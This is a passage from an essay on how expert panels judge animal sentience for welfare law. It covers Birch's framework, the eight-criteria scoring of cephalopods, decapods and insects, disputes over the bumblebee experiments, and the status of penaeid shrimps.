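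Scientists who sign public declarations have no legal powers. The names on the 2024 New York Declaration show that some researchers take invertebrate consciousness seriously, but people who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the list does not show how many reject that view.

### When expert panels disagree

Birch concedes that different expert panels could easily sort the same animals differently. He classes all adult insects as candidates, but he can imagine a panel accepting only bees and fruit flies. That panel might classify other adult insects as investigation priorities, along with sharks, rays, hagfish and lampreys. He thinks it would be a problem if much depended on such a close judgment, which is one reason he wants provisional protection for investigation priorities.

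Even his own conclusions vary with the question. In 2021 his team's review recommended that the government protect all decapods, including shrimps that scientists had barely studied, so that a lack of research would not leave some unprotected. His 2024 book lists penaeid shrimps, a group that includes many farmed prawns, as an investigation priority. He can defend both conclusions because the review recommended what a law should cover, while the book assessed the evidence for each group. But a panel that doesn't explain which of these it is doing will look inconsistent.

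People with a stake in the outcome can exploit disagreements between experts. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, warned that a low standard of evidence for sentience would make this easy, and compared the problem to the six-decade fight to ban leaded petrol in the United States. His example was two experiments on shore crabs by Magee and Elwood. In 2013, they reported that crabs spent less time in a shelter where they had received electric shocks. In 2016, using a slightly different design, they did not find that crabs learned to avoid such a shelter. A fishing company could cite only the second experiment, and an animal welfare group only the first.

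Campaigners also publish their own assessments. In August 2026, Animal Ethics (2026) released a report on decapod sentience as part of an international campaign for aquatic animals. Being part of a campaign does not make the report wrong, but a ministry should ask someone independent to check it.

Researchers also have interests at stake: if entomologists on a panel classify fly larvae as an investigation priority, they are recommending more money for their own field. But excluding them would leave the panel without the people who know most about larvae. Andrew Crump, a biologist on the 2021 review team, argues that scientists can advise on policy without sacrificing their integrity. He points out that sentience researchers contributed to the UK's 2022 Act but not to the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966, and he finds the British definition of sentient animals much more plausible.

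A reasonable compromise would be to publish the experts' interests, as the Animal Sentience Committee does for its members, and to appoint some experts who are known to disagree. Farmers and animal welfare groups could submit evidence without voting on the classification. Birch wants both sides represented when citizens discuss precautions, because costs such as the price of a stunning machine are relevant there, though they have no bearing on whether crabs feel pain.

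Panels should also publish their reasoning. The 2021 review was free to read, and two external experts checked it. A panel could go further by listing the experiments that found nothing, recording any dissent, and separating its account of the evidence from its view of how much evidence is enough. A minister who rejected the conclusion would then have to explain which part was mistaken.

Panels also need to define their terms. UK officials widely use a scale, designed for intelligence assessments, on which "realistic possibility" means a probability of at least 40%. Birch thinks that figure is too high and uses the phrase for possibilities that may be much less likely. If an expert panel used the phrase in his sense to describe sentience in snails, an official who knew only the government's scale could greatly overestimate how likely the panel thought it was.

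### Whether seeking agreement sets the standard too low

Adenitire warns that a search for consensus may settle on the least demanding position everyone can accept, and fears that Birch lowers the standard further by including philosophers who deny that animals have any moral status.

Birch's main defence is that a policy needs broad support. The philosopher Cristina Lafont imagines a citizens' panel that studies the arguments and recommends compulsory veganism, while most of the public remains unconvinced. Imposing such a law would be undemocratic, and elected politicians would be unlikely to pass it. Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel on such a radical change. A law giving crabs a right not to be killed for food would face the same difficulty.

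Once people agree that they must consider precautions for crabs, a citizens' panel can choose between possible precautions by majority vote. Members who think that crabs don't matter can argue against an expensive precaution, but they cannot veto it.

Still, Adenitire's worry fits what has happened in Britain. When the government extended its bill, the animal welfare minister assured the shellfish industry that there would be "no direct impact" on it, the campaign group Surge reported in *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*. People can more easily agree that crabs are sentient when nobody has to treat them differently. Broad support for recognising an animal as sentient therefore doesn't guarantee support for protecting it, which Birch's citizens' panels would have to win.

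*In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (Pepper 2026) criticises a more recent proposal by Birch, which denies insects a right against harm that is necessary for health or farming. Pepper and Adenitire both want stronger protection than Birch's minimum, and his framework lets them argue for it before a citizens' panel. If they persuaded a panel, their proposals would have some of the public backing they now lack.

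## Scoring the evidence for a group of animals

A panel judging whether crabs are sentience candidates faces hundreds of experiments of uneven quality, most of them on a few convenient species. In LSE's 2021 review of cephalopods and decapods, Birch's team combined evidence of this kind from more than 300 studies. The team checked each group of animals against eight criteria and stated how confident it was that the group met each one. It then assigned a grade based on how many criteria it was confident the group met.

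### The eight criteria

The team started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some were too narrow for invertebrates. One required opioid receptors, for example, although an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to meet. The working party accepted any response to injury that resembled a human one, but people start to pull their hand off a hot stove before they feel pain, so a similar reflex in a crab is poor evidence that the crab feels pain.

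Four of the new criteria concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour.

| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural** | | |
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to damaging stimuli | Some nerve cells in a squid's fin fire only when a touch is hard enough to damage the tissue |
| Integrative brain regions | Brain regions that combine information from several senses | An octopus uses touch and sight together to find its way in a maze task |
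| Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | After an injection of acid into an octopus's arm, the nerves between arm and brain stay active |
| Analgesia | A response to harm that changes with painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals | Stressed crayfish avoid the bright arms of a maze, but explore them again after an anti-anxiety drug |
| **Behavioural** | | |
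| Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward | A hermit crab tolerates a stronger shock before leaving a good shell than a poor one |
| Flexible self-protection | Protects the particular part of the body that is hurt | A shore crab with an irritant in one claw rubs it with the other claw and avoids walking on it |
| Associative learning | Learns to connect harm with a neutral cue, or learns a new way to avoid it | Cuttlefish stop attacking their favourite prey after researchers coat it with bitter quinine |
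| Analgesia preference | Seeks a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | An octopus in apparent pain comes to prefer the chamber where it received a local anaesthetic |

The neural criteria concern whether the nervous system could support sentience, and the behavioural ones concern whether the animal acts as if feelings guide it. No single criterion proves that an animal is sentient, though the team considers analgesia preference particularly compelling. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any.

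### How confident the evidence allows a panel to be

For each criterion, the team chose one of six levels of confidence. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means the team is convinced, though some doubt remains. "Medium" means worries about the reliability of the evidence keep the team from being convinced. "Low" means there is little evidence either way. "Very low" and "no confidence" mean the evidence is seriously inadequate or does not exist.

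The hermit crab experiments produced a striking result but justify only medium confidence. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found that crabs left good shells at an average of 17.7 volts and poor ones at 15.0 volts. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0465) only because they tested for a difference in one direction. The more usual two-directional test would have given p = 0.093, which scientists would not normally call significant. The shells also differed in shape, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crab in the poor ones.

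In a later experiment, crabs that could smell a predator were more likely to stay in their shells when shocked, as they would be if they were weighing one danger against another. But the smell of mussels, a possible food, had the same effect.

"Low confidence" describes the state of the research and does not mean that the animal probably lacks the feature. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, the manuscript of a later update by the same team (Schnell, Browning and colleagues), replaces the lowest levels with the label "no research found".

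### From a count to a grade

Only criteria with high or very high confidence count towards the grade.

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | What the team recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; more research on their sentience is not urgent |
| 5–6 | Strong | Regard them as sentient in animal welfare law; more research is advisable |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Do more research; legal protection may still be reasonable, for instance if close relatives have stronger evidence |
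| 2 | Some | Do not rule out sentience |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Say "unknown" if studies are missing, and "unlikely" only if good studies show that the other features are absent |

The review's scores for three groups cover most of this range. True crabs include shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs. Penaeid shrimps include the whiteleg shrimp, which shops often sell as king prawns.

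| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| Integrative brain regions | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Integrated nociception | High | Low | Low |
| Analgesia | High | Very high | Medium |
| Motivational trade-offs | Medium | Low | Low |
| Flexible self-protection | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Associative learning | Very high | High | Low |
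| Analgesia preference | High | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria met** | **7** | **5** | **1** |
| **Grade** | **Very strong** | **Strong** | **Unknown** |

Most of the gaps come from missing studies. Octopuses do not meet the criterion on trade-offs because nobody had tested this directly. In one experiment they gave up attacking hermit crabs that carried stinging anemones, but the researcher did not vary the food to see whether they would risk more stings for a better meal. Crabs do not meet the criterion on integrated nociception because nobody had traced the pathways that carry injury signals, although their other sense organs do connect to integrative brain regions. The team found no evidence about analgesia preference in any decapod.

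The shrimps' scores reflect some negative or ambiguous findings as well as a lack of research. Researchers who put strong acids and alkalis on the antennae of white shrimps, which are penaeids, saw no grooming or rubbing. A study of crustacean brains found that whiteleg shrimps have smaller versions of the integrative regions seen in crabs, so it is unclear how much these regions still do. The team did not consider either result enough to conclude that penaeids fail a criterion, and it did not conclude that any other group fails one.

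A single experiment can change a grade. Robyn Crook injected acid into one arm of pygmy octopuses and confined them in a chamber they had liked. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, stripped away some of the skin and later avoided the chamber. When she gave them the local anaesthetic lidocaine in a different chamber, the grooming stopped and they came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses injected with only salt water did not change their preference. Crook used only seven or eight animals per group, but her results led to high confidence that octopuses meet two criteria, analgesia and analgesia preference. Without those results, octopuses would probably have met five criteria in 2021, the same number as crabs.

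The scores also depend on the team's judgement. The published version of its update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), counts six criteria for octopuses, one fewer than before, and six for cuttlefish, two more. Squid rose from four to five, but the team still calls the evidence for squid "substantial", even though five criteria were enough for "strong" in 2021.

### What the five-of-eight line was for

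The team says that animal welfare law should regard a group of animals as sentient once it meets five of the eight criteria. Fischer and colleagues call this the "five-of-eight threshold". Only octopuses and true crabs reached it in 2021, but the team did not treat it as a strict minimum and recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, partly because a law covering true crabs but not lobsters would confuse people.

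Birch's later standard for sentience candidates does not require a fixed number of criteria. He considers spiny lobsters and caridean shrimps (a group separate from the penaeids) to be clear candidates, although each met only two criteria in 2021. The 2021 team described the evidence for caridean shrimps as "substantial", but under its own rule two criteria amount only to "some evidence".

An animal could meet five of the eight criteria and still not be a sentience candidate, because none of the eight covers what a panel would need to know to design precautions, such as which temperatures the animal can tolerate or how quickly a killing method works.

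### Three refinements

Fischer and colleagues defend the five-of-eight line but propose three changes meant to reduce false positives without adding many false negatives.

Fischer and colleagues think evidence that an animal lacks a feature should weaken the case for protecting it. In the 2021 count, an animal gets nothing for a criterion whether careful experiments have shown that the feature is absent or nobody has looked for it. The 2021 team distinguishes these cases only in its advice about what to do next. However, Fischer and colleagues would not make any criterion compulsory, because a compulsory criterion can only rule animals out and would probably add more false negatives than it removed false positives.

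Fischer and colleagues would also give the criteria different weights and award points according to the quality of the evidence. For example, analgesia preference might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points. Birch's team had rejected numerical weights as partly arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues reply that the exact numbers matter less than the relationships between them, and that people who disagree with the numbers can change them to see whether the decision changes.

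The following illustrative example gives each of two imaginary species a score out of eight points. Nociceptors and integrated nociception are worth half a point each, and analgesia preference is worth two points.

| Criterion | Points available | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | 0.5 | Robust: 0.5 | No studies: 0 |
| Integrative brain regions | 1 | Robust: 1 | Robust: 1 |
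| Integrated nociception | 0.5 | Robust: 0.5 | No studies: 0 |
| Analgesia | 1 | Robust: 1 | Weak: 0.25 |
| Motivational trade-offs | 1 | No studies: 0 | Robust: 1 |
| Flexible self-protection | 1 | No studies: 0 | Robust: 1 |
| Associative learning | 1 | Robust: 1 | No studies: 0 |
| Analgesia preference | 2 | No studies: 0 | Robust: 2 |
| **Weighted total** | **8** | **4** | **5.25** |
| **Criteria met under the 2021 rule** | **8** | **5** | **4** |

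Under the 2021 rule, species A has strong evidence of sentience and species B does not. If the criteria are weighted and the threshold stays at five, B has strong evidence and A does not. But B would fall below the threshold if analgesia preference were worth 1.5 points instead of two. A panel that saw this could then concentrate on how much that criterion matters.

Weighting could also deal with overlap between criteria. In her foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether animals that meet the criterion on analgesia also tend to meet the one on analgesia preference. Octopuses met both because of a single experiment, so counting the two criteria separately seems to overstate the evidence. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, maps how the criteria depend on one another. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2022), in *Pain sentience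 criteria and their grading*, drop or merge several of them. They think flexible learning and the ability to prioritise, together with evidence about how the brain is organised, are enough to attribute pain to an animal.

The third refinement uses evolutionary relationships. Nobody has studied nociceptors in fleas or scorpionflies, so both would score very low on that criterion without this refinement. But they are the closest relatives of flies, and every insect examined so far has at least some of the genes for detecting damage. Fischer and colleagues would count this as some evidence that fleas have nociceptors. They would be more careful with traits that evolve and disappear quickly. For example, living in colonies with a division of labour arose three times in one subfamily of bees and disappeared as many as twelve times, so finding it in one species is only weak evidence that the others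 have it.

These refinements would make a panel's reasoning easier to check, but a total of 5.25 can look like a measurement when it is a summary of opinions. A panel that uses weights should also publish its confidence levels so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Simple worms and severed spines

Irvine's work also raises the possibility that the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, could pass. That would strengthen Andrews's case against markers.

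The insect biologist Meghan Barrett, who worked on the three refinements, replies that by Irvine's own account the worm fails the criterion on integrative brain regions. Scientists have mapped every connection in its nervous system, so this is good evidence that it lacks such regions. Birch's team also tries to exclude behaviour that has a simple explanation. For example, hungry worms tolerate more danger, but hunger may just dull their ability to detect it, so the team would not count this as a trade-off.

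Barrett's reply is a good reason to treat worms differently from insects, but the 2021 count doesn't guarantee that they will be. A worm without integrative brain regions would also fail the integrated nociception criterion, because that requires nociceptors to be connected to those regions. It could still be rated "strong" if it met five of the remaining six criteria. The refinement that counts negative findings would make that rating less likely.

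Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery test markers of sentience on things that most people agree are not conscious: spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and single-celled organisms, unconscious people, and mammals and birds that have lost the upper part of the brain. Many of these meet some of the criteria, and unconscious people meet all four neural ones. Rats without the upper brain can still protect an injury flexibly, and cats without it can learn simple associations.

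Fischer and colleagues answer that the threshold for "strong evidence" was meant to tolerate some false positives, so meeting it doesn't amount to proof. The unconscious people are also less of a problem than they seem, because the checklist assesses kinds of animals, not their state at a particular moment. A patient under anaesthetic belongs to a species that can certainly suffer, so we should expect the patient to have the necessary nerves and brain regions.

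The rats and cats are more troublesome, since they show that some of the behaviour can occur without the parts of the brain that many theories consider essential. Birch's team has partly dealt with this by making the criterion on learning stricter. A rat's spinal cord can learn to connect two stimuli that overlap in time, so *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), the team's response to commentaries on the framework, requires more than this. Learning across a gap between a cue and a shock, for example, is stronger evidence, because some experiments suggest that people need to notice the cue consciously to do it well.

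The team also checked whether crabs could learn without their brains. In 1981, two researchers had reported that shore crabs could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks after the brain had been disconnected. The team acknowledged that this finding, if true, would have undermined the criterion. But the researchers had left out 40% of their data, and the effect disappeared when all of it was included.

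The criterion on flexible self-protection has not been similarly revised. Until it is, a panel should give it less weight when the behaviour could come from the spinal cord or lower brain, or from their equivalents in an invertebrate.

### From one species to a whole order

Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, objects to extending findings from one species to an entire order. Decapods include about 15,000 species, and scientists have tested very few of them for any of the eight criteria.

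Birch's team replies that animal law has always generalised in this way. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, but nobody concludes that the sentience of an unstudied antelope is unknown. If the team had scored every decapod species separately, almost all would have been "unknown". It instead scored branches of the order, such as true crabs or spiny lobsters, because species within a branch are more closely related than decapods as a whole.

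The comparison with rats is a fair appeal for consistency, but it makes the inference look safer than it is. All mammals share a neocortex with the same six layers, whereas decapod brains vary more. Crabs seem to combine information mainly in one pair of brain structures and lobsters in another, and in whiteleg shrimps the structures that crabs use have shrunk. In *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, Comstock (2022) asks whether pain occurs in the suborder that contains crabs and lobsters but not in the one that contains penaeid shrimps. He also points out that the drugs given to penaeids may have made them drowsy instead of relieving pain.

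An inference from shore crabs to edible crabs is therefore much safer than one from crabs to king prawns. A panel can make both inferences, but it should lower its confidence in the second, as the 2021 team did in its scores.

### A checklist for pain

All the criteria except integrative brain regions concern harm or its relief. Solms (2022), in *Truly minimal criteria for animal sentience*, finds the criteria sensible but says the team never explained the focus on pain in terms of what sentience does for an animal. An animal that enjoyed food and disliked being cold, but had no sense of injury, would score badly.

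Birch shares this concern. Octopuses scored well because scientists had looked for signs of pain in them. He thinks that if nobody had looked, it would have been wrong to ignore other evidence, such as their play. He now says that evidence of attention, working memory, planning or sophisticated learning can also make an animal a sentience candidate.

He defends the pain criteria on practical grounds, because severe pain matters a great deal to animal welfare law and most existing experiments tested for it. Schnell and colleagues also give the second reason. Both are good reasons to use the checklist to summarise existing research, but they don't justify treating a low score as conclusive.

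*Dimensional welfare beyond pain* proposes keeping the checklist and adding a second framework that describes an animal's experience along five dimensions. The checklist would establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, and the dimensions would show what matters to it besides pain. This would help a ministry write better rules for octopuses, but it would not help an animal that fails the checklist because its feelings have nothing to do with injury. A panel could protect that animal only if it accepted other evidence when deciding which animals count as sentience candidates.

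## Applying the bar to vertebrates and adult insects

Birch classifies all adult vertebrates and all adult insects as sentience candidates, even though scientists will never test every species of fish or beetle for signs of pain. In each group, he extends the evidence from a few well-studied species to their relatives because they share a brain structure that may produce feelings.

### All adult vertebrates

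For vertebrates, that structure is the midbrain. According to Merker's theory, the midbrain and some connected regions combine sensory information with information about the body's needs to select what the animal does next. Sharks, rays, lampreys and hagfish all have these regions, although lampreys and hagfish are jawless and only distantly related to other fishes.

Researchers have looked for signs of feeling in only a few kinds of fish, and some of that work grew out of experiments on rats. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes how Michel Cabanac and a colleague made thirsty rats go through a tunnel to drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness, so the researchers could predict how much they would drink at untested combinations. Cabanac proposed that the cold felt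 bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance. He and his colleagues applied the same approach to iguanas, goldfish and trout.

The neuroscientist Brian Key has argued that fishes cannot feel pain because they lack a neocortex. A panel can accept fishes as candidates without refuting him. If the midbrain theories are right, a shark that nobody has tested could feel something for the same reason a trout could.

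### Insects that keep eating while injured

In 1927 the entomologist Harold Bastin published photographs of a dragonfly eating its own detached abdomen, and of a wasp with no abdomen drinking syrup that dripped out behind it. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. They knew of no insect that limped on an injured leg. Reports like these influenced the 1991 working party, which singled out cephalopods as the invertebrates most likely to be sentient. Birch's team later revised the working party's criteria.

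The reports are less conclusive than they look. Clusters of nerve cells in an insect's thorax and abdomen may handle injuries locally while the brain deals with food and danger. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, add that human soldiers sometimes fight on after life-threatening wounds. They also note that Eisemann's team did not measure how hard insects pressed down with a crushed foot.

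Even the older writers hedged about insect pain. V. B. Wigglesworth observed that caterpillars hardly react to a nip with forceps, but he was sure that insects could feel pain from some stimuli, most clearly heat. Eisemann's team advised experimenters to inactivate an insect's nervous system before injuring it.

One direct test for pain in honeybees found no evidence of it, because injured bees drank no more morphine than uninjured ones. But insects lack the opioid receptors that morphine binds to, and the bees had morphine and ordinary food available at the same time, so they may not have connected the morphine's later effects with the right feeder.

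### The bumblebee heat experiment

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat to get better food. They let 41 bumblebees from eight colonies into an arena one at a time. The arena had four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink squares marked one pair and yellow squares the other.

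At first, all the feeders were at room temperature. The researchers then heated the pads under the first pair, which always held 40% sugar, to 55 °C. When the cool feeders were just as sweet, the hot pair's share of feeding visits fell from 50% to 30%. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees avoided the heat less. Landings without feeding also fell, from an average of 2.45 in the first foraging trip to 1.09 in the last. This suggests that the bees were choosing by remembered colours and positions instead of sampling each feeder.

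The experiment used pads at only two temperatures, although Birch's book describes various temperatures. It therefore could not show bees accepting gradually more heat for gradually more sugar, a result that would have been closer to Cabanac's.

In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda dispute the statistics. They argue that a very simple mechanism could add a fixed amount of appeal for sugar and subtract a fixed amount for heat. Evidence of flexible weighing requires an interaction, meaning that heat changes how strongly the difference in sugar affects the bee's choice. Gibbons's team reported an interaction (p = 0.039) after leaving out nine bees that did not show the expected preferences before the heating began. Read and Nityananda re-analysed the data and found no support for the team's conclusions.

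The two sides disagree mainly about whether the analysis should allow each bee to react differently to heat. In *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), Gibbons's team replied that it should, because the bees' reactions varied widely. The team corrected its original p-value to 0.033 and still found an interaction with all 41 bees included (p = 0.037). In the critics' simpler analysis, the interaction ran in the opposite direction and disappeared when they removed a single bee. The critics maintained their position in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs* (January 2026).

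Gibbons's team seems right that an analysis should allow for differences between bees, but a result that changes direction with the choice of analysis needs repeating with more animals. The team also ran a follow-up with unheated feeders that held only water. The bees' choices did not differ significantly from those they had made when the heat and sugar were present. That supports the idea that they were using memory, but the test involved only ten bees, too few to detect a modest difference.

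Even if the result is secure, a well-informed sceptic can accept that the bee's brain weighs heat against sugar and still doubt that the bee feels anything as it does so. Brown and Birch could find no study of whether people need to be conscious to make such trade-offs. They think the bee experiment mainly refutes the claim that insects are reflex machines.

### Moods, memory and attention

For insects, Birch gives at least as much attention to evidence that does not concern pain as to evidence that does. In a judgement-bias test, researchers teach an animal that one cue means a reward and another means no reward or a punishment, then show it a cue in between. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from ambiguous information, and stressed rats behave similarly.

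Bees' responses to ambiguous colours also change after good or bad experiences. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned that a blue target offered sugar water and a green one did not. Bees that received an unexpected drop of sugar beforehand flew to a turquoise target faster than other bees. *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (Procenko, Read and Nityananda, 2024) reports that stress had the opposite effect. Physically stressed bees were less likely to enter the chamber they associated with a high reward when the colour was ambiguous. Two of these researchers are the critics of the heat experiment, so their objection to it does not come from a general hostility to research on insect emotions.

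However, a bee could expect less without feeling gloomy. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the drop of sugar may simply have increased the bees' appetite, making them readier to try anything. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, and that later work tested this explanation and still favoured an emotion-like bias. They also give a good reason for caution. Animals that receive inescapable shocks often stop trying to escape, even when they could. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced the same behaviour in headless cockroaches.

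The evidence about memory is harder to explain by appetite. Trace conditioning is learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time, and in people it seems to need conscious attention. For example, a distraction between a tone and a puff of air to the eye stops people from learning to connect the two. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues found that fruit flies could learn across a gap using sight. Distraction disrupted this learning, which used different brain mechanisms from learning without a gap.

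Macri, Baciadonna and Giurfa describe a similar result in honeybees, which learned to associate an odour with sugar. A feather stroke or a flash of light during the gap between the two prevented the learning, but the same distractions did not impair it when the odour and the sugar overlapped. Bees, like people, can therefore learn across a gap, and distraction disrupts this learning in both. Birch points out that people also learn to blink at exactly the right moment, and that the insect experiments have not tested this kind of timing.

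Macri and colleagues also gave honeybees mild shocks when they entered a compartment lit with blue light. The bees learned to avoid it, and later the light alone raised their body temperature and breathing rate. The bees that learned best showed the largest changes. The researchers call this a "fear-like state", which is a fair description if it leaves open whether the bees felt afraid.

*Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) discusses an experiment by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues which suggests that one bumblebee's emotion-like state can spread to another.

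### The central complex and its critics

Barron and Klein argue that the insect central complex performs the functions that Merker attributes to the vertebrate midbrain. These functions include tracking the body as it moves, using copies of the brain's commands to the muscles, and assigning value to the animal's needs, so that a thirsty animal under attack flees before it drinks.

The argument supports feelings in insects only under R5, the most inclusive of Birch's five positions. The two structures can be compared to two programs that sort the same list by different methods. If feelings depend on the details of the method, or on the kind of nerve cells involved, the similarity in function may not be evidence that insects have feelings.

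Key rejects the conclusion for another reason. In 2021, he and two colleagues argued that an animal can feel a stimulus only if its brain also monitors and predicts its own processing of that stimulus. They examined the wiring of the fruit fly's brain and concluded that flies cannot feel pain because their brains lack the connections needed to do this. This objection is more useful than pointing out that flies have small brains, because researchers can look for such connections. But it depends on one theory of consciousness, and a panel would need to be very confident in that theory before using it to rule out every fly.

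Shelley Adamo's scepticism does not depend on a single theory. She points out that engineers can build robots that avoid damage and learn from it, though nobody thinks the robots feel pain. She also argues that feelings would probably require extra nerve cells, which are a burden for a small animal, so evolution would have favoured insects that avoided injury without having feelings. The robots are a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, which makes Barron and Klein's evidence about the brain more important. The argument about nerve cells is weaker, because nobody knows how many a feeling requires.

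### Scores for six orders of insects

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the eight criteria from the cephalopod and decapod review to six orders of insects. The team's article *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* gives these totals for adults:

| Order | Criteria met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
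| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | Substantial |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 | Substantial |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 | Substantial |
| Beetles | 2 | Some |

Flies and cockroaches scored higher than crabs had in 2021. Both met all four neural criteria and the associative learning criterion. According to Fischer and colleagues, flies also met the criterion on trade-offs, and cockroaches met the one on flexible self-protection. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but they found large gaps in the evidence. In a summary of the review, Barrett, Chittka and colleagues note that most of the data for each order came from one or two species.

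Fischer and colleagues calculate that insects would meet seven criteria if a panel assessed the whole class together. That count combines abilities found in different species, and nobody has found all seven in one. A group's score can therefore depend heavily on how broadly a panel defines the group.

The scores also differ from Birch's judgement. He is most confident about bees and fruit flies, but bees meet only four criteria, fewer than cockroaches, so a panel that used only the checklist would rank cockroaches higher. Bees score low because much of the case for them comes from memory, learning and judgement bias, which the checklist mostly leaves out.

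Crickets may now meet more of the criteria than they did in 2022. ScienceAlert reports that a team at the University of Sydney touched the antennae of house crickets with a probe heated to 65 °C. The crickets were twice as likely to groom the antenna as after a touch from an unheated probe or no touch. They groomed mostly on the heated side and tapered off over several minutes, which makes a simple reflex less likely. The team says crickets now meet five criteria, two more than in 2022. The experiment accounts for only one of those two, so a panel should check the basis for the other. The finding matters in practice because farms rear more than 370 billion crickets a year.

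### From bees and flies to every adult insect

For other insects, Birch relies on the central complex, which all adult insects have, rather than assuming that they share the honeybee's memory. Most have never had their memory tested, and some may perform badly. Daniel Turner-Evans and Vivek Jayaraman report that the form of the central complex varies between species, but that the individual nerve cells connecting to it have changed remarkably little over 500 million years of arthropod evolution. Birch treats larvae separately because their central complex is not fully developed.

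Birch also thinks it would be a double standard to accept every fish as a sentience candidate but only some insects. People who accept sharks and lampreys rely on evidence from a few other fishes and on a midbrain that all fishes share. By the same reasoning, evidence from bees and flies, together with a central complex that all adult insects share, supports accepting all adult insects.

The comparison is inexact because a shark has a vertebrate midbrain, whereas a beetle has a different structure that may do a similar job. Someone who thinks that only the midbrain itself can produce feelings can consistently accept the shark and reject the beetle. Birch can answer that this person should still take the broader theory seriously, and that anyone who accepts bees because of their central complex has no good reason to leave out beetles. But this answer does not work against someone who accepts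 bees because of their memory and learning, since that person would see the beetle's central complex as only part of the evidence needed and find the rest missing.

Birch's argument also supports the first condition for candidature more than the second. A shared brain structure may create a realistic possibility that a scorpionfly can suffer, but it does not show what harms scorpionflies or how to protect them, so they should be investigation priorities at most. The same problem arises for little-studied fishes, so demoting only the insects would be a double standard.

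Classifying adult insects as sentience candidates would greatly increase the number of candidate species. Birch counts about 45,000 species of vertebrates, against about a million known species of insects and probably more than five million in all. Some people respond that they could then never walk or drive again. Birch replies that accidentally harming insects while walking or driving is unlikely to count as gratuitous.

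He admits that consistency can instead lead a panel to keep only bees and fruit flies among the insects and to demote sharks and lampreys. This would be more cautious about the evidence, but the dividing line would be hard to defend, because cockroaches meet as many criteria as flies do, and sharks have the midbrain that is sufficient according to some theories. A better compromise would be to keep sharks and cockroaches as candidates and examine the other insect orders one at a time.

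### What the New York Declaration says about insects

The 2024 New York Declaration finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

The declaration covers "all vertebrates", but it does not specify whether "insects" means every species or includes larvae. Its statement about irresponsibility closely resembles Birch's first condition for candidature, but the declaration does not require that we know enough to design precautions. A scientist could therefore sign it and still regard most insects as investigation priorities.

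In *From insect cognition to sentience*, a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Macri and Giurfa argue that uncertainty about definitions and methods should lead to new experiments, not prevent them. They suggest further research on trace conditioning, emotional states and insect brain structure. Such experiments could show whether a beetle or moth shares the abilities of bees and flies or only the brain structure that may produce them.

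## Applying the bar to shrimps, larvae, spiders, snails and worms

Birch lists five groups as investigation priorities: penaeid shrimps, insect larvae, spiders, gastropods (snails and slugs) and nematode worms. People farm, keep or experiment on members of every group. None yet meets the bar for sentience candidates, and each needs different evidence to meet it.

### Penaeid shrimps

Penaeids include the whiteleg shrimp, the most produced species in aquaculture by weight. Farmers harvest about 440 billion of these animals a year. They commonly cut off the eyestalks of breeding shrimps to make them mature faster, and usually kill shrimps in a slurry of ice and water.

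Birch accepts crabs, lobsters and caridean shrimps as candidates, but he treats penaeid shrimps separately, partly because of their brains. Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues stained the brains of thirteen lineages of crustaceans to find the hemiellipsoid bodies, paired regions that combine information from several senses and support learning and memory. Decapods generally have them, and each one in a coconut crab contains about 250,000 nerve cells. In whiteleg shrimps, which are penaeids, they have shrunk. Nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so a structure that shrinks this much may no longer do anything important. Birch takes seriously the possibility that some crustaceans evolved sentience and later lost it.

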